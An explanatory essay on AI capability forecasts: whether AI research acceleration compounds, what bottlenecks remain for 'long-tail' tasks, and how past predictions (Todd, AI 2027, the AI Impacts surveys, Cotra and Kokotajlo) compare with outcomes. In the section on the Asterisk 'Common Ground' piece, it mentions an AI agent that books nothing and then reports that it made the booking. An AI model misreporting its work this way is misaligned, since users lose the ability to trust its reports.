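The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they all draw on data about Anthropic, and several use the same METR estimate or the same staff surveys. The earliest date is also the most doubtful. Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November, so keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate means relying on a few unusual ones. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those runs may match the present pace for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027. The authors investigated why the model failed but reached no strong conclusions.

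In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This doesn't fit easily with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by contributing independently. The straight-line extrapolation typically assumes weaker research taste at the start, which is one reason its date is later. It also leaves out any further acceleration from automation, which makes it a useful check on the others.

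### Would the acceleration continue?

Even if the pace of AI progress doubles once, it won't necessarily double again. Rodriguez describes how two years of progress might take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. If each round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will take less than two years in total. If each takes 80% as long, the total stays under five years. If each takes as long as the last, AI keeps improving at a steady rate.

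Which pattern holds depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

People could also slow the process on purpose. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so a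 90-day wait could prevent a new model from helping to develop its immediate successor. The November forecasts assume no substantial slowdown of this kind.

### What faster research can't supply

Most of the methods that forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 don't forecast what happens afterward, because they project only the abilities used in AI research. The AI Futures Model also calculates how much faster AI progress would then become. Faster progress would let AI do the remaining tasks only if better AI research is what those tasks require. Some may instead require examples from workplaces, results that take months to arrive, or knowledge that nobody has written down.

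Here are three hypothetical tasks that AI would master in ten years at the present pace. Collecting examples starts once the research is finished and takes time in proportion to the number required.

| What the ten years consist of | If research goes ten times faster | If AI also needs only a tenth of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years of research | 1 year | 1 year |
| 5 years of research, 5 of collecting examples | 5.5 years | 1 year |
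| 1 year of research, 9 of collecting examples | 9.1 years | 1 year |

Faster research alone barely helps with the third task. People who expect rapid coverage aren't very worried about this because automated researchers could invent methods that let AI learn each task from fewer examples (last column).

Such methods are possible, because people already learn this way. A new support specialist becomes competent within months by watching, making mistakes and asking colleagues about things that nobody wrote down. An AI that learned equally well could do the same, and it could pool what its copies learned. A thousand copies working in a thousand companies would together gain 83 years of experience in a month. The AI would also need only a few examples to learn a rare task, such as handling a dispute over a Victorian wall.

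But automated researchers would have to find those methods first, and they can make fast progress only on what they can test quickly. They could find out within hours whether a new design is better at mathematics, but finding out whether it helps an AI remember a colleague's preferences for six months takes six months, unless a shorter test reliably predicts the result. Automated research might therefore widen the gap between easily tested tasks and the rest before it narrows it. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR warns that its focus on work with checkable answers could make the acceleration look larger than it is. But METR also cites evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects.

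Some delays would remain even with a perfect learning method. An AI can't find out in March whether a family's plan for the summer worked, and it can't ask a company's staff what they know until the company gives it access to them. If the AI needed only a short introduction, like a new employee's, the task would probably count as covered under Davidson's definition, which allows organisations a year to make the necessary changes. Work that takes people many years to learn would be harder to cover, especially when few people do it and each attempt takes years, as with leading a project the size of Scalyr.

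## How accurate have the forecasts been?

It is too early to check forecasts that AI will be able to do every task by 2042 or every occupation by 2098. A few people predicted human-level AI by the end of 2025 and were wrong, but most dates for full coverage are still in the future. Some forecasts of single tasks, benchmark scores and company revenue can now be checked. Comparing them with the results shows whether forecasters have tended to expect too much or too little, though mainly for work that is easy to measure.

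### Forecasts made since late 2024

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares the previous 18 months of progress with what AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and the public had expected. He also grades his own forecasts, including several made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has an interest in finding that others underestimated progress, but he is open about his own misses.

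| Question | Most forecasters | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | below Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
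| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | range included the outcome | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | possibly too high | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In every row, AI progressed faster than most people expected, though by how much is uncertain for LiveCodeBench Pro. The benchmark sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard, and a model that solves most of the easy ones may solve hardly any of the hard ones. Todd doesn't specify which problems his 53% covers, so other published scores on the benchmark may differ widely from it.

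The share of work that AI assists is the measure closest to the long tail, because it isn't limited to one kind of task. The forecast error for this measure was small. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which counts working hours rather than tasks, reports a median forecast that AI will assist 18% of American work hours by 2030. The share would need to grow only about 26% a year to rise from 5.7% to 18% in five years, so that forecast could also turn out too low. But assistance is a much weaker standard than coverage, since a worker who gets help with a task may still do most of it.

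The misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons are probably one mistake. The same models and training methods improved all three, so anyone who underestimated those methods would have been wrong about all three. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% (0.71) is almost as big as one from 10% to 20% (0.81), and far bigger than one from 10% to 12% (0.20).

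Another group, the 421 survey respondents described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), did better. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they made predictions for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
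| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about two of the five benchmarks and too optimistic about one, so Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong. But they were an unusual group, and they were forecasting only a year ahead. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected AI to do every task by 2030. While the survey was open, OpenAI also announced o3, a reasoning model that scored 24% on FrontierMath, which gave later respondents a very useful clue. Even so, the group predicted only about half the actual revenue.

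### A famous problem in mathematics

The biggest miss may be in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The examples given in the question were the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

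Nobody has formally validated the result, and Todd notes that validation could take several years. If it holds, the median was 28 years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Someone who makes fourteen 7% forecasts should expect about one of them to come true, so the result alone doesn't make his forecast absurd, but he calls it "woefully off". He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

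At least one forecast was too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks as false. But if OpenAI's proof is correct, McLau was far closer to the right date than the median researcher. Grading forecasts as true or false hides how close they were. It also penalises people who name early dates, because forecasts with late dates can't be graded for decades.

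### The 2016 milestones, ten years on

Forecasts from the first AI Impacts survey can be checked over a longer period. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists 32 tasks and the median number of years researchers expected it to take before AI could do each one. As few as 24 people answered some of the questions. The outcomes below are approximate because no one has tested AI against the exact wording of every task.

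| Task | Expected in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | About on time; a program beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About on time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | A few years early |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks at school | 2026 | About three years early |
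| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Probably about 25 years early |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, including choosing what to prove | 2059 | Disputable, but far closer than expected |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed its date |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | Missed its date, apparently still unmet |
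| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | Not yet due |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for university students, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the equivalent for school pupils. In 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records as gold-medal standard. Models have since solved nearly all of FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly harder than the Putnam's. It is less clear whether AI has reached the theorem-proving milestone. OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of open problems besides Navier–Stokes, but other people had posed them, and the survey required an AI to come up with its own.

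One milestone resembles the office part of the long tail. Researchers expected that by 2024 AI would handle telephone banking as well as human operators, including one-off requests, without annoying customers more than the operators do. It is hard to establish whether AI can do this. Banks automate many calls, but a fair test would need to include rare requests and ask customers about their experience. The contest results are much easier to grade, so they get most of the attention.

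Later surveys revised some of these dates. Researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to write a best-selling novel by 2034, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That paper gives the earlier forecast as 2059, but the 2016 survey's own figure of 33 years means 2049. The 2019 respondents also expected robots to assemble LEGO sets sooner than the 2016 respondents had. They were right to expect faster progress in general, but robotics has improved much less than AI writing.

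### Errors of speed and errors of order

The 2016 survey contains errors of both speed and order, which need different corrections. Forecasters make an error of speed when they put the tasks in the right order but expect all of them too early or too late, and an error of order when the tasks arrive in a different sequence than they predicted.

Researchers expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best Putnam entrants, but it took roughly nine, so their forecast was too long by a factor of 3.7. Applying the same correction to their LEGO forecast would make it much worse, which suggests that they were not too slow about everything. They expected robots to be able to assemble any LEGO set after 8.4 years. Dividing by 3.7 shortens that to 2.3 years, or late 2018, when robots still could not do it.

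Errors about the order in which AI will master tasks matter especially for the long tail. If AI masters 999 tasks ten years earlier than forecast and one task ten years later, nearly every forecast was too pessimistic, yet full coverage may still come later than forecast.

Cotra underestimated progress on some tasks and overestimated it on others. In later comments on the 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Erdil, she wrote that performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. This seemed to carry over to real use after a moderate delay, and it was the main reason she shortened her forecast. But she had also expected people to have an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping before AI could do coding tasks of an hour or more, and the coding came first. She still found agents useless for her own purposes, and she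 counted the lack of such an assistant as some evidence for a longer forecast. If the assistant had arrived as well, she wrote, her forecast would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

Her mistake is understandable, because a person can book a flight in a few minutes with no special training but needs years of training to do an hour of programming. However, a program can run tests on code thousands of times a day, while a real booking involves somebody's money, an unfamiliar website and preferences the traveller may not have mentioned.

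Erdil drew the same distinction when he defended a long forecast. Progress in mathematics and revenue had been two or three times faster than he expected, but he thought progress in agency, executive function and coherence over long periods was still about on trend. He therefore shortened his 40-year median to 30 years instead of dividing it by two or three. This is sensible if the last tasks require those abilities, but progress in them is harder to check than progress in mathematics because no comparably clear measure existed.

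Greenblatt also thought the dialogue had held up well, though progress looked substantially faster to him than in Erdil's median scenario. He put his own forecast at roughly the geometric mean of Cotra's 13 years and Kokotajlo's four, which is about seven years. Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027 at first. Research benchmarks had improved faster than he expected in 2024, but large new models had appeared more slowly. A few years after the dialogue, he judged that AI was a few months behind his fast scenario, having roughly reached the stage where millions of people treat an assistant as a colleague.

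Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed on a test they can judge without relying on impressions. Kokotajlo has many ideas for machine-learning experiments but doesn't write code. He predicted that within four years, AI assistants would be able to build and run most of these experiments while he designed them and interpreted the results. Erdil expected this to take more than 15 years. The four years end in late 2027, and AI's progress in coding so far clearly favours Kokotajlo's prediction. Erdil has agreed to move towards Kokotajlo's view if that prediction proves correct. However, the test concerns programming, the kind of work on which AI has improved fastest.

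### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it includes numbers for particular months. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI was mostly right. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected more AI-generated propaganda than appeared.

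In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project grades its own predictions, so the assessment has the same conflict of interest as Todd's. The project estimated in February that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The score depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the project preferred to average by category.

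The scenario overestimated progress on software repairs. It predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its revenue predictions were too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Todd reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, while the scenario's prediction for the largest company at that point was $38 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions held up. Agents that run personal errands struggled to find users in 2025, as predicted, while coding agents spread quickly. However, the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the actual lead was closer to zero.

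Progress was furthest behind the scenario in how much AI speeds up research. Much of the gap arose because the starting estimate, for early 2025, was too high, as AI Futures Project acknowledges. It wrote the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The scenario has AI making algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October implies a speedup close to or above that, if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration.

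In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the beginning of 2027. Stretching the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 gives these dates:

| Pace relative to the scenario | AI takes over coding |
|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 70% | October 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

This is simple arithmetic, but in February the authors thought the real date would be somewhat later because companies can't keep increasing computing power and staff so quickly. One of their benchmarks for the end of 2026 also looks out of reach. A central version of their original model puts the 80% coding horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. METR measured about four hours in early 2026. Reaching 120 hours by December would take nearly five doublings in about nine months, or one every eight weeks.

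The grades so far cover only the years before AI takes over its own development. The scenario's boldest claim, that superintelligence follows within a year, can't be tested yet, and a good record on revenue and benchmarks is little help in judging it. The authors also moved their own dates later during 2025, then sharply earlier in November 2026.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders and enthusiasts have been the main source of overestimates. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false. It also rejects the programmer Victor Taelin's claim that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. Taelin used "AGI" to mean an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

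By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five of the eleven forecasts it tracks and graded four of them as missed. Besides Musk's, the misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The fifth forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The site is anonymous and deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so the 20% success rate isn't a fair estimate of anyone's accuracy.

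Some of these grades are also disputable. AI Futures Project predicted that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 and judged that prediction fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of coding agents. AI Forecast Ledger counts Altman's similar prediction as a miss. The grade can depend on whether the grader accepts a coding agent that works alone for an hour or wants to see companies using agents in many kinds of jobs.

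Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done pretty well. That rule works for promises about particular abilities, but Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists was a more serious miss and would still have been wrong with 18 more months. Reading scans is the most visible part of a radiologist's job and the part most like a benchmark, but the forecast failed on the rest of the job.

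More cautious forecasts have done well on the economy as a whole. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and he reports that there haven't been any.

### Does it follow that people underestimate the tail?

There is good reason to think that these errors mean AI will also cover the remaining tasks sooner than forecast. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to do original mathematical research only two years before it could do every task, so they evidently considered it one of the last things AI would learn. If it has arrived decades early, their reasons for expecting everything else to take so long deserve less trust. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is harder to dismiss than a test score because customers are paying for work they want done. The general factor in AI ability is further evidence, since models that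 improve at mathematics usually improve at many other things.

But the 2024 survey undermines the first of these arguments. Its median date for solving a famous open problem was about 2054, 12 years after its combined date for AI doing every task that human workers do. The two dates can be consistent, because nobody had solved those problems. But AI may have done something researchers considered harder than all ordinary work while still failing at much of that work. Mathematics was probably a poor indicator of how soon AI would do the rest. Revenue can also grow very quickly from a few kinds of work, such as programming.

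At the end of 2025, AI completed 72.6% of the computer chores in OSWorld, about the same as people. The forecasters in the survey of 421 people had underestimated that score. Anyone who corrected for their mistake would have become more confident that AI could do office chores, but in early 2026 agents still couldn't copy a finished article into two publishing systems for a researcher at Epoch AI.

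Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected AI to do every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well, though the second group did slightly better. People can evidently agree about the next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will cover the long tail of tasks, because they disagree about how much the scores mean.

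*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the magazine Asterisk. Its contributors include the writers of *AI 2027* and two computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Both sides thought that AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

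Their standard is a human travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure but won't send a customer to London by accident. An AI might fail to navigate the website, book nothing and then report that it had made the booking. They attribute such failures to the long tail of errors, because a system can do well on average and still behave far worse than any person in its worst cases. The *AI 2027* side thought developers could plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably would within ten. Kapoor and Narayanan expected the fixes to take much longer, and expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

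The first half of the statement is coming true on schedule, as the FrontierMath scores show. Another part already looks doubtful: both sides expected that in early 2029 AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. If OpenAI's mathematical results hold up and count as science, they contradicted that expectation within a year.

Judging by this record, a task's apparent intellectual difficulty is a poor reason to expect AI to take a long time to master it. Late dates for well-specified problems are therefore hard to defend, but the record doesn't show when AI will handle tasks that nobody can score. A working assistant for everyday errands would be much better evidence about those tasks than another benchmark. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant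 worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.
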